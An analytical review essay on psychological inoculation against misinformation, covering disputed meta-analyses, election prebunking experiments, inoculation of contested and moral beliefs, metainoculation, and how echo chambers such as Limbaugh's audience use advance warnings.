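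Players who doubt more may also be doing so for either of two reasons: they demand more evidence before accepting a headline, or they find every headline less plausible than before. The measure of response bias rises in both cases. Knowing which has happened would help show whether inoculation closes minds, because someone who only demands more evidence would still accept a claim that came with enough of it.

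The largest study in the reanalysis did show better discernment. Among 13,564 people who played *Bad News* online, the AUC rose from .88 to .91. But the study had no control group, and it used only two true headlines, both from widely covered stories. Players were nearly certain these were true before they started, so the game could hardly raise doubts about them. They were much less sure about the three false headlines, which the researchers had invented. A game that made people warier of anything uncertain would produce the same result.

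A later study in India found a much larger improvement (d = 0.45) among 1,002 people. They all rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2026), in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, used the same headlines with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for half of them. The AUC was .73 before the game and .72 after it, and doubt did not increase significantly either. Even participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so easier headlines may not fully explain the Indian result. The new experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 but could easily have missed a smaller one.

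### A larger analysis finds the opposite

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

Some of the people behind this analysis, including van der Linden, developed interventions of the kind it evaluates. That is not a reason to dismiss it, and their critics also have a preferred alternative, training people on many examples instead of teaching them rules. A better reason for caution is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, as Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the dispute. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items that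 are unrealistically easy to recognise once someone has explained the trick, adding more of them does not remove it. Stafford does not know whether they do, praises the open data and code, and comes away somewhat more convinced that inoculation works.

A third analysis, the 2025 preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, found that inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older people did not improve discernment and made people more likely to call information false. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without adding doubt. The preprint is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments with one another as well as with a control group, and it covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people.

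Most participants in the preprint received no inoculation, so its result contradicts Simchon and colleagues less directly than it appears to, though the samples are about the same size. According to the preprint's supplement, the inoculation group had 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis and 2,711 of the 30,530 in an extended one. Another 1,466 received inoculation together with feedback. Media literacy training had far more participants, so the preprint provides more evidence about that training than about inoculation.

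Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had earlier found in favour of inoculation in a meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. It has been widely cited, including in the American Psychological Association's consensus statement. Their *Correction* (2025) changed the description of the method, which had specified only randomised trials, to include quasi-experiments. Leaving out the one quasi-experimental study made little difference to the results. About two weeks after the correction, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about the meta-analysis in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, for the studies both teams analysed, Lu and colleagues also seem to have found that inoculation mostly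 lowered the credibility of real news.

### Why the analyses disagree

Differences in precision could explain part of the disagreement about discernment. If inoculation improves discernment slightly, an analysis of a few small controlled experiments would often find no significant difference, while one with 37,025 people would find a consistent benefit. Both teams would then be reporting their data correctly. Precision does not explain the disagreement about doubt, where Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear increase and Simchon and colleagues found none.

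The statistical models differ too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated scores for each person and then averaged the changes across experiments. Simchon and colleagues fitted one hierarchical model to all the experiments, so each estimate draws on the others. The network preprint converted rating scales into a choice between true and false. It treated answers at the middle of a scale as missing and excluded people with missing answers, losing 27.68% of participants overall. This is a considerable drawback because people who often answer "not sure" are the ones whose doubts a study of response bias should measure.

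The test materials probably matter at least as much as the models. Many experiments use only two or three true items. With two, a person can accept none, half or all of them at any given threshold, and one badly chosen headline can change the result. Seabrooke and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the variation between studies. Drawing test items at random from a larger pool makes a result depend less on any one headline, and Spiridonova, Stavrova and van Beest (2025) take such a random-stimuli approach to the side effects of inoculation in *Does protection come at a cost?*

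The trials also differ in what counts as a correct answer. Some ask people to tell true news from false, whereas many of the video trials ask them to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. People can get better at spotting manipulation without getting better at spotting false news, since some true stories use emotional language and some false ones don't. *Bad News* teaches players to treat polarisation as a sign of misinformation, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers also cover politics in a polarised way. A person who applies that lesson consistently will reject some accurate reporting.

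The most plausible reading is that inoculation often improves judgement a little on material resembling the training, and that some versions also make people more doubtful. Neither side has shown that its result holds for every format. Teams outside the dispute could help by testing the games and videos with many true and false items of similar difficulty. By mid-2025, Pfänder and Altay had begun their own signal detection meta-analysis, and they considered it still unclear whether such interventions improve discernment or just add scepticism.

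### What happens to trust in true content

A few experiments show more directly when people become more suspicious of true content. In one of the studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, people who had just played *Go Viral!* rated true posts as more manipulative than people in the other groups did. A week later this difference was gone, but the players still rated false posts as more manipulative. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also describe an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A warning of that kind doesn't help people decide what to be suspicious of.

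Stafford also cites Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, as independent evidence that people become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. As its title indicates, the study covers misinformation interventions more broadly, so it is weaker evidence about inoculation than about this risk in general.

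Other results are more encouraging. Most of the six videos Biddlestone and colleagues tested did not measurably improve discernment, but the three in their first study did not change viewers' opinion of harmless content. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a similarly favourable result from a newer experiment with a short briefing.

Practice with feedback may reduce the side effect. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which some only played *Bad News* and others also did exercises with feedback on whether their answers were right. Doubt rose by 0.35 after the game alone and by 0.16 after the game with feedback. Discernment barely changed in either group (−0.05 and 0.06), perhaps because *Bad News* teaches people what misinformation looks like but teaches them little about what reliable news looks like, and good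 judgement requires both.

Separating judgement from doubt is also useful when testing warnings on language models. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested warnings and prebunking examples on three fairly small models. On a version of LLaMA, prebunking examples generated by an automated pipeline raised the criterion by about 0.3 and changed the AUC by less than 0.005. An unrelated message had about the same effect, so the content of the examples is unlikely to explain the change. On Gemma, the generated examples made discernment worse, lowering the AUC by 0.072, whereas a bare forewarning raised it by 0.061. Models are not people and these results vary a lot, but developers who add such a warning to a system's instructions would need to check how the system then treats true claims.

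### Does the forewarning help?

If the forewarning in a prebunk causes the extra doubt, leaving it out might prevent that doubt and keep the benefit. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested this as part of three survey experiments on claims of election fraud in the United States and Brazil.

The prebunks countered rumours of fraud with short factual accounts of how officials keep elections secure, such as by testing voting machines and maintaining voter lists. In the first two experiments, each account began with a forewarning that politically motivated groups were using misleading tactics. These prebunks made people more confident in the elections. Before the American midterm elections of 2022, 75.4% of those who read them said that Joe Biden had definitely or probably been the rightful winner in 2020, compared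 with 71.8% of those who read unrelated articles. Among Republicans, the figures were 38.5% and 32.5%. In Brazil, where the survey followed the 2022 presidential election, 63.4% of people who read a prebunk expressed confidence in that election, compared with 56.6% of the control group.

The third experiment, in January 2023, compared prebunks with and without the forewarning. Its 2,030 American participants had also taken part in the first, but the messages dealt with different rumours. Both versions showed each rumour next to the facts. Participants then judged true and false statements about elections. The table shows how many people believed the false ones.

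| | Unrelated articles | Prebunk with forewarning | Prebunk without forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Republicans | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |

Both versions also made people better at recognising true statements, so they did more than add doubt. But the statements closely matched what the prebunks had explained, so this tested whether people had learned some facts about elections. It does not show that they would judge an unfamiliar claim better.

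The results for broader attitudes were less clear. Carey and colleagues measured confidence in two elections and several beliefs about how common fraud was and how much it mattered. The prebunk without a forewarning significantly affected five of these six measures, while the prebunk with a forewarning significantly affected none. They infer that the facts produced the effects. But two versions that work almost equally well can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and when they compared the two directly, they found a significant difference on only one measure. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that the forewarning added anything, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

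The evidence of harm is a little stronger among Republicans. The forewarning significantly weakened the prebunk's effect on their belief in false statements and on their discernment, although Carey and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. They suggest that the warning reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom many of them consider biased. Fogarty explains in the Lucy Institute's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people told they might be misled can become more sceptical of the message telling them. The version with a forewarning also included an extra introductory article, titled as a warning about false rumours, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a single sentence.

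These results fit McGuire's early experiments reasonably well. McGuire and Papageorgis found that a warning helped mainly when the defence contained only reasons supporting the belief, and Carey's prebunks already presented the rumours to readers. If other experiments confirm that the forewarning is unnecessary in such cases, a prebunk could work without any claim about the motives of people who disagree. Readers would then get facts they can check without being given a new reason to distrust the other side.

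### True headlines are not sound objections

All of these trials rely on researchers knowing which headlines are true or which posts are manipulative, so that they can count mistakes. But a true headline is seldom a good argument against something the reader believes, and most tests include few such arguments or none. A high score therefore does not show that inoculated people would recognise a sound objection to their own views.

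Overall scores can even hide a loss of openness. Return to the person who accepted 70 true and 40 false headlines before training, and suppose that half of each kind suited the person's opinions and half did not. At first the person treated both halves alike, accepting 35 of the 50 true headlines in each. After training, the numbers might look like this:

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
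|---|---|---|
| Welcome headlines (50 true, 50 false) | 45 | 20 |
| Unwelcome headlines (50 true, 50 false) | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 25 |

The totals match those of the successful training described earlier, and d′ has risen from 0.78 to 1.20, but the person now accepts 25 of the 50 unwelcome truths, down from 35. A trial that reported only the totals would appear to show better judgement. This case is invented, and Carey and colleagues found nothing like it, since their prebunks often helped the most misinformed people most. But only separate results for welcome and unwelcome items can rule out such a pattern.

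A better test would give people sound and unsound arguments on both sides of the question that the inoculation addresses, and measure how far each argument changed their minds. If inoculation improves judgement, it should make people less persuaded by the unsound arguments but no less persuaded by the sound ones. Researchers could usually agree on which arguments are sound for a claim about vaccines or voting machines. That is much harder for a moral view that nearly everyone holds, because the researchers who judge the arguments will probably hold it too.

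## Does inoculation also protect false, contested and moral beliefs?

Inoculation can protect a false belief as well as a true one. It takes a person who holds the belief, a warning that someone will attack it, and an answer to the attack that satisfies the person. The belief need not be true and the attack need not be a bad argument. The template behind the prebunk about the doctor and the vaccine would have served a cigarette company in the 1950s just as well:

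> People may try to frighten you off cigarettes with figures about lung cancer. They will say that smoking must be the cause, but the figures alone do not show that. Smokers differ from other people in many ways, such as where they live and how much they drink, and any of these could explain why they get lung cancer more often.

This text is invented, but tobacco companies did make similar arguments at the time. Its reasoning is much like that of the vaccine example, and it is right that a correlation alone does not prove a cause. But it misleads by leaving out other evidence, for instance that the risk of lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes people smoked. A smoker who had never heard of that evidence could not have told from the wording that the vaccine prebunk was sound and this one was not.

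Even in his first experiments, McGuire tried to protect at least one belief that has not lasted, that people should have a chest X-ray every year. American health authorities gave up this advice decades ago. McGuire averaged his results over several truisms, so we can't say how well inoculation protected this one. But the method did not require anyone to check whether the advice was good.

Inoculation works on the reader in the same way whether or not the message's writer is right about the position it protects. Psychologists who work on prebunking often describe it in a way that makes this easy to miss. In *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era*, Compton, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) review the use of inoculation on contested science and repeatedly write of protecting "desirable" positions. Most scientists would agree on which positions those are for climate change and vaccines,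 but the message's writer decides what counts as desirable.

Truth may still help in practice, because a convincing refutation is easier to write when the facts support it. Compton and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that tested whether inoculation could protect 2,167 Americans against an online petition, which claimed that more than 31,000 scientists had signed a statement that there is no evidence for human-caused global warming. On its own, the petition lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.48 standard deviations. Some participants first read a detailed inoculation, which pointed out that the signatories included Spice Girls and *Star Wars* characters and that 31,000 people would be only 0.3% of American science graduates. Others read only that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make scientists seem divided, and that 97% of climate scientists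 in fact agree.

The detailed version had an effect of d = 0.75 and the brief one of d = 0.33. So specific facts about the petition more than doubled the protection, and someone defending a false belief would usually have fewer such facts to offer. But the brief version worked too, and anyone can write that their opponents are politically motivated and use misleading tactics. (Some of its effect probably came from the 97% figure, which is a fact about the science and not about the opponents.)

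### From truisms to controversies

McGuire tested inoculation only on truisms, beliefs that nobody questions, and critics doubted that it would work on anything more controversial. If they were right, it would be of little use to propagandists or public health officials. The best evidence that it does work on controversial beliefs is a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains. Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues (2020), in *Inoculation Theory*, a briefing for the American military, report that it pooled 54 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Inoculated people resisted attacks about 0.43 standard deviations better than people who received no message, and also better than people who read only reasons supporting their belief.

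Their average comes mostly from research after McGuire, much of it on contested topics. Kitsch and colleagues mention genetically modified food, the legalisation of marijuana and experiments on animals. The meta-analysis found no support for the prediction that inoculation would work best on people who cared moderately about an issue. Protection began to weaken after about 13 days.

On a controversial topic, some of the people who receive an inoculation will disagree with the belief it is meant to protect. Michelle Wood's 2007 experiment on agricultural biotechnology, summarised by Compton and colleagues, included 558 people who began as supporters, opponents or neutral. Wood gave some of them a message that raised and answered objections about inadequate testing, health risks and environmental risks. Everyone later read an attack of the kind activists make. Afterwards the inoculated participants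 were more favourable to biotechnology than the others, and the effect was about the same size among supporters, neutral people and opponents (standardised coefficients of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.19).

The opponents had no existing belief in biotechnology for the message to protect. It changed their minds, or at least kept them from becoming more hostile. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that one could call this ordinary two-sided persuasion, but they prefer to call it "therapeutic" inoculation, by analogy with vaccines that treat an illness a patient already has. The analogy is unfortunate because it likens disagreement to an illness. It is reasonable to ask whether a new crop has been tested enough, and the answer may differ between crops.

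Inoculation also works on moral disagreements, where its success need not depend on the quality of the arguments. In 2003, Robin Nabi showed 127 supporters of medical experiments on animals a video that attacked such experiments as cruel. Most had first seen an inoculation with either strongly or mildly emotional pictures. According to Compton and colleagues, the inoculation worked when the emotional intensity was consistent throughout. After the attack, those participants averaged 4.84 on the attitude measure, compared with 4.50 when the intensity was inconsistent and 4.45 without any inoculation. The gain of 0.39 is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the experiment was small. Still, the inoculation's success depended on how well the pictures matched, which has no bearing on whether animal experiments are justified. An opponent of animal experiments could use the same finding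 to prepare an audience against the scientists' case.

### Movements, campaigns and companies

The intelligent design movement has used inoculation to promote its view that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer, which biologists reject. *The use of inoculation techniques in intelligent design communication strategies* (Waidelich, 2015) tested the movement's inoculation strategies on 113 people. One group received an inoculation in favour of intelligent design, and participants then watched an episode of the television series *Cosmos* that argued against it. The inoculation did not make people significantly more favourable to intelligent design.

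This is one of the few direct attempts to protect a scientifically false belief by inoculation, and it failed. But its three groups averaged fewer than 40 people, so it could easily have missed an effect of the usual size. Waidelich also found the *Cosmos* episode extremely persuasive and suggests that it may have overwhelmed any other effect. Even so, the result shows that a well-made case for the truth can sometimes persuade people who have been warned against it.

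Election campaigns can often guess what their opponents will say, so they have reason to inoculate their own supporters. *Inoculation theory* (2024), a review of the field, cites experiments on inoculation through a campaign's direct mail and before televised debates. Compton and colleagues add that campaigns can protect a candidate's character this way, as well as their policies. This helps voters if the opponent is about to spread a lie. But it also makes supporters less likely to believe a true accusation that they should know about, for instance that the candidate took money from a company and then voted for its contract.

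Companies do the same with their customers. In 1926, long before McGuire, the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company published *Health Heroes*, an illustrated story about vaccination. Compton (2024) argues in *Regarding Early 20th Century Vaccination Rhetoric* that the story used inoculation as a rhetorical strategy. A life insurer has a financial interest in its customers staying alive, so the company's interest, the customers' interest and the medical evidence all favored vaccination.

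They do not always coincide. *Inoculation theory* cites studies that tested inoculation against rivals' comparative advertising, accusations of corporate wrongdoing and customers' anger when a service fails. Another study used it to prepare inexperienced investors for a financial crisis. Warning investors that prices will fall, and that panic selling usually costs them money, is often good advice. But a fund manager who has made bad investments could send clients the same warning, and it would make them slower to withdraw their savings when they had good reason to.

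Inoculation may also spread beyond the people who receive it. Compton and colleagues report that inoculated people talk about the issue more, and that the more they talk, the more resistant they become. They compare this to herd immunity and see it as an advantage. It is an advantage when the message is accurate, but a mistaken inoculation would presumably spread the same way.

### Warning people against a warning

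If either side of a dispute can inoculate its audience, one side can also inoculate people against the other side's inoculation. John Banas and Gregory Miller tested this in *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda* (2013) and called it metainoculation. Their 312 participants watched 40 minutes of *Loose Change: Final Cut*, a film which argues that the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 is false. There were three main groups:

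- The control group received no inoculation before the film.
- The inoculation group first read a page of text against the conspiracy theory. For some, the text gave facts that contradicted the film's claims, and for others it explained the faults in the film's logic.
- The metainoculation group read the same kind of text, but only after a message that warned them about inoculation itself.

Both kinds of inoculation made people less likely to believe the film, and the factual version worked better. Kitsch and colleagues point out that one page of text had this effect against a 40-minute, professional-looking film. But the page had less effect on people who had read the warning about inoculation.

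Kitsch and colleagues explain that the warning described how inoculation works and told participants to consider both sides and think for themselves. It did not dispute anything in the inoculation. Banas and Miller, quoted by walliswallis in *OU Study* on the forum Metabunk, suspected that it worked because the words "sheep" and "independent thinker" appeal to values Americans care about. They also noted that the warning had led people to reject "an empirically accurate and logically sound deconstruction" of a conspiracy theory.

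The experiment therefore shows that a warning can make people less receptive to a true message. The metainoculation was closer to a bare forewarning than to a full inoculation, and it worked by making people suspicious of whoever spoke next. If the film's makers had spoken next, it might have made people suspicious of them instead, but Banas and Miller did not test that order.

Kitsch and colleagues see metainoculation as a promising way to encourage independent thinking. Banas and Miller also thought that doctors, officials and teachers might need it against inoculation by disreputable people. That is a fair point, since someone whose community has taught them to dismiss every critic may need to learn how inoculation works before they can listen to one. But in this experiment, the call to think independently left people more open to a false theory. That is hard to describe as independent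 thinking, unless the term only means relying less on the text. We cannot tell from the results whether participants weighed both sides more carefully and were misled by a skilful film, or simply did not want to seem easily led.

We also don't know how reliable the effect is. Waidelich also gave some participants a metainoculation against the intelligent design movement's messages, and it did not make them significantly more likely to reject intelligent design. That experiment had the limitations described above, so it is only weak evidence against Banas and Miller's result. When two sides warn people about each other, it would be optimistic to assume that the more accurate warning will be more effective. The order of the warnings and the appeal of their language may also matter.

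### Values that people hold without reasons

In political arguments, people often treat values as needing no further justification. In *Values*, the social psychologist Maio (2002) gives the example of abortion, which one person opposes because it threatens the sanctity of life and another supports because it promotes freedom. Both have strong feelings about the value they appeal to. Maio observed that researchers had only recently begun to ask what reasons people have for such values.

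Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that many values are cultural truisms like the ones McGuire studied, and that people often have very few reasons for them. They tested this in three experiments by asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values. People who already have good reasons for a value should be able to list them and then rate the value as before, while people without such reasons have to make some up and may find that they don't quite match the strength of the original feeling.

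In the first experiment, people who analysed their reasons changed their ratings of the values. To test whether this happened because they lacked reasons, Maio and Olson gave some participants in the second experiment reasons supporting the values. Analysis did not change those participants' ratings. In the third experiment, the effect appeared in people with differing scores on a range of personality measures. Among "high self-monitors", who watch closely how they come across and adjust their behaviour to suit, the ratings given after the analysis were also worse at predicting related attitudes.

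The second experiment is the most important because it counts against a simple alternative explanation. People who have to explain almost any feeling may seize on whatever is easiest to put into words and then adjust the feeling to fit, even if they have good reasons for the value that are hard to express. That would not clearly explain why supplying reasons prevents the change, although a list of supporting reasons might simply have encouraged people not to change. The results fit Maio and Olson's view well, but they show only that people lack ready reasons for their values, and good reasons may still exist.

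Reasons also seem to affect how people act on a value. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) asked some participants to think about the reasons for their views on equality. These participants then behaved in a more egalitarian way in a minimal group experiment, in which researchers divide strangers into groups on a trivial basis and see whether they favour their own group. Thinking about reasons had an effect beyond that of reminding people of the value. So a person who merely agrees that equality matters may be less likely to act on it than someone who has thought about why.

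### Attacking and defending equality

If values are truisms, McGuire's theory implies that an attack should weaken them and that inoculation should protect them. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) tested this in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, using a message that argued against equality. In their first experiment, some participants prepared by coming up with reasons for equality (an active supportive defence) and others by refuting objections to it (an active refutational defence). Both groups were less persuaded by the attack than people who had not prepared.

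In the second experiment, some participants wrote their own refutations, some read reasons for and against equality that the researchers supplied, and some did both. The effects of the two defences were additive, and participants who did both were the most resistant to the attack.

These results differ from McGuire's, in which supportive reasons gave little protection and writing a defence worked less well than reading one. On equality, people who came up with their own supporting reasons resisted the attack better. The most likely explanation is that most people have heard equality discussed at school and in politics, and can make a case for it if given time. Few of McGuire's students would have had much to say about penicillin or chest X-rays. If so, equality is a truism only in the sense that people have seldom worked out a defence of it, though they are able to.

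Bernard and colleagues also found that people who had prepared produced more arguments against the attack. Those who produced more arguments considered equality more important afterwards and had more favourable attitudes on related issues. This is better evidence that inoculation makes people argue back than Papageorgis and McGuire had found in 1961. But the researchers controlled only who received a defence, not how many arguments each person produced, so the arguing may have been a sign of resistance rather than its cause. People who produced more arguments also did not necessarily produce better ones.

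This matters because some arguments against equality deserve an answer. According to the levelling-down objection, if equality is good in itself, then making the better off worse off without helping anyone would be an improvement in at least one respect, which strikes many people as absurd. Some philosophers have therefore given up equality as a basic value and argue for giving priority to the worst off instead, while others have defended equality against the objection. Someone who takes the objection seriously and still values equality has learned something, unlike someone who dismisses it because they expected an attack on equality. But a rating of how important equality is would count both as successfully inoculated.

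### When inoculating a value fails

Inoculation does not work for every value or commitment. Sims (2016), in *Using Inoculation to Protect Value-in-Diversity Attitudes*, tried to protect people's belief that a diverse workforce is good for an organisation, but found no overall effect. The favourable attitudes of people from minorities were more vulnerable to attack, and inoculation helped only people who were more involved in the issue. The involvement result may be an exception to Banas and Rains's finding that involvement makes no difference, but it needs replication before anyone relies on it, because it appeared only in part of the sample after the main test found no effect.

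Workplace diversity is a more contested value than equality in general, and people may resent an employer lecturing them about it. In an earlier dissertation, *Communicating Value-in-Diversity Campaigns*, Sims (2008) predicted that campaigns for diversity would provoke reactance, the urge to push back when one feels pressured, among members of the majority. If so, an inoculation could create some of the opposition it is meant to prevent.

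Some researchers want to apply inoculation to this resistance too. *Let's Influence That Attitude Before It's Formed* (2023) estimates that American organisations spend $8 billion a year on diversity, equity and inclusion training and notes that resistance from members derails many programmes. It proposes promoting the training by inoculating people against reactance. An employer who does this warns employees about their own objections, not about somebody else's propaganda. Some of those objections may be prejudice and others fair criticism of a bad course, and a warning about resistance in general does not help anyone tell them apart.

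Even commitments people choose for themselves can be hard to protect. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested inoculation messages on people who had made New Year's resolutions. The messages produced a sense of threat but did not strengthen people's attitudes to their resolutions, their confidence or their intention to keep them. People may give up on a resolution because they are tired or busy, without being persuaded by an argument. Inoculation defends against persuasion, so it should protect a value best when the value is challenged by an argument.

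A value that nearly everyone shares and few people have had to defend may be easy to shake by argument and also fairly easy to protect. The evidence is thin, because the experiments that both attacked and inoculated a value dealt only with equality. A clever speaker can unsettle someone who has no reasons ready, even if the value is sound, and a warning from someone they trust can keep them loyal to it even if it is not. So whether people abandon a value under attack or keep it after an inoculation is not good evidence about whether they should hold it.

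## How do echo chambers use advance warnings?

A community can use repeated warnings to teach its members to distrust anyone who might challenge its beliefs, so it doesn't have to answer their arguments one by one. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls such a community an echo chamber in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018).

Nguyen distinguishes an echo chamber from an epistemic bubble, in which other voices are simply missing, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might hear about every new development in opera and ballet but not that their country is sliding into fascism, even though each friend is intelligent and reliable. Members of an echo chamber may often hear outsiders but don't believe them. They trust one another far more than anyone else, and to count as a member, a person must accept certain core beliefs, which include the reasons for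 distrusting outsiders.

A person in a bubble has no particular reason to dismiss an outsider, so one good article may be enough to change their mind, while the same article might achieve nothing in an echo chamber. Several studies have cast doubt on both bubbles and echo chambers by showing that liberals and conservatives visit much the same news sites. Nguyen points out that this is evidence only against bubbles, since it shows what people see and not how much they trust it.

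### How an attack can strengthen the leader

In some echo chambers, hearing disagreement makes members more confident. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism and explains it with an imaginary cult:

1. The leader teaches followers that ghosts from Mars control the mind of everyone outside the group.
2. The leader predicts that outsiders will deny this and call the group a cult.
3. Outsiders do so.
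4. Followers already have an explanation for the denials, so they do not treat them as evidence against the ghosts.
5. The leader's prediction has come true, so followers trust the leader more and are readier to believe the next one.

The fourth step is what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, which means telling people in advance that others will disagree so that the disagreement carries less weight when it comes. Nguyen describes this as a kind of inoculation, but the leader uses only half of McGuire's method, giving a forewarning without a refutation. Followers learn why outsiders will deny the ghosts, but not why the denial is mistaken. The fifth step, in which the attack makes people trust whoever warned them, goes beyond McGuire's research, which tested whether a belief survived an attack.

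The prediction is a poor test of the leader, because outsiders would deny the ghosts whether or not the ghosts existed. Health officials can also gain credit from an easy prediction. If they warn that people will blame a vaccine for a doctor's death, and somebody does, readers may trust the officials more, although such a headline was likely even if the vaccine was safe. But the officials also explained why the timing of a death proves little, and readers can better judge them by that explanation.

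Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate. In 2016, members of a right-wing forum on Reddit believed that a liberal conspiracy was running a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. One of them, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered. The other members already believed that the conspirators controlled the press and staged events to discredit the right, so they decided that Welch was a paid actor and took the incident as further proof. Their general belief that the enemy fakes evidence let them explain away the incident without having to predict it.

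Nguyen has found some version of the mechanism in every plausible echo chamber so far. This is one philosopher's impression, not a survey, but the echo chambers Nguyen believes exist are varied. They have formed around multi-level marketing, liberal activism, particular diets, CrossFit and opposition to vaccines.

### Preparing the excuse in advance

The forum's excuse was common. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) explains that believers can always rescue a conspiracy theory by adding more conspirators. They can say that the conspirators planted the evidence or bribed the witness, or that a newspaper that investigated and found nothing was part of the plot.

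Boudry and Braeckman's *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* distinguishes two ways of protecting a belief system from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument people bring in from outside the system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is part of the system itself. Their metaphor is looser than McGuire's because it involves no weakened version of the attack. Karl Popper, who credited the philosopher Hans Albert with the term, wrote that every theory can be "immunized" in this way (quoted in lecture slides by Ondráček, 2021). True theories can therefore have this protection as well as false ones.

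An advance warning can turn an immunizing strategy into a defence mechanism. Suppose somebody first suggests that Welch is an actor after Welch has found no children. The suggestion looks like an excuse, because it is made just when members need it to save the theory. If members have heard for months that their enemies stage events, the same suggestion follows from what they already believe. It no longer feels like an excuse, but it is no better supported than before unless they had good evidence of staging to begin with.

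An advance warning can most easily supply an explanation of why people object. A movement can tell its members that critics are corrupt, jealous or brainwashed without knowing what the critics will say. Psychoanalysts have sometimes explained a patient's rejection of an interpretation as "resistance", a sign that the interpretation had touched on something the patient was repressing. An analyst who tells patients this at the first session can use it to answer any objection they raise later.

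Advance warnings are less useful for the motte-and-bailey strategy, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named after a type of castle whose defenders, when attacked, gave up the open bailey and withdrew to a stone tower, the motte. A healer might say that a diet cures cancer and then, when a doctor asks for evidence, say only that it helps patients stay hopeful. The healer has to make this switch during the argument, not in an earlier warning. But Boudry and Braeckman observe that a skilled pseudoscientist may also accuse critics of misrepresenting the theory, and a warning can easily prepare followers to accept that accusation. Followers who have often heard that doctors twist the healer's words will be slower to notice that the healer's claim has changed.

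### Rush Limbaugh and the news

Nguyen developed the concept from *Echo Chamber* (2008), Jamieson and Cappella's study of American conservative media, which examined the talk radio host Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. They describe Limbaugh as inoculating his audience by presenting opposing views to rebut them. He also constantly warned listeners about journalists. From January to November 1996, he discussed the mainstream media on every show, as often as he discussed President Clinton.

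Limbaugh's main charge was that journalists had a double standard. In October 1996, for example, he complained that a network was happy to have Clinton's adviser George Stephanopoulos as a reporter, but that any network would fire whoever proposed hiring Limbaugh. According to Jamieson and Cappella, listeners who accepted the charge and then spotted an instance of bias could feel clever for seeing through it and count it as evidence of the larger pattern. This is much like the last step of Nguyen's mechanism, except that the listeners found the evidence themselves.

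Audiences warned about media bias were likely to find some even if the news was fair. People tend to notice coverage that favours the other side and overlook coverage that favours their own. A meta-analysis of 59 studies, which Jamieson and Cappella cite, found no bias in newspapers and only negligible bias in news magazines and television news.

In surveys from 1996, Limbaugh's listeners rated television news and newspapers as less fair than other people did, but did not avoid either. During the primaries, 63% regularly watched the national evening news, compared with 58% of people who listened to no political talk radio. For daily newspapers, the figures were 53% and 38%. In Nguyen's terms, many of these listeners may have been in an echo chamber, but they were not in a bubble. By 2004 this had partly changed, because Fox News had given conservatives an alternative. That year, 47.4% of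 Limbaugh's listeners did not watch the mainstream networks' news, compared with 37.6% of people who listened to no talk radio.

Limbaugh taught his audience to distrust journalists selectively. In his broadcasts on 47 dates around the 1996 election, Jamieson and Cappella counted 52 attacks on the mainstream media and 76 favourable citations of it. He credited the *New York Times*, for example, when it published a story that embarrassed the Clinton administration. Regular listeners therefore learned when to believe the paper, which may be harder to unlearn than blanket distrust. They could truthfully say that they read it and sometimes agreed with it.

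It is less certain that Limbaugh caused the distrust, since people who already disliked the mainstream media had more reason to listen to him. To test this, Jamieson and Cappella had people of all political views listen to recordings of talk radio for a week. Afterwards, among those who had heard conservative hosts, conservatives were more likely than liberals to agree that the news media get in the way of solving society's problems. But the same gap appeared among people who had heard *Talk of the Nation*, a National Public Radio programme that did not share Limbaugh's politics. An hour of political talk a day may simply have reminded participants of opinions they already held.

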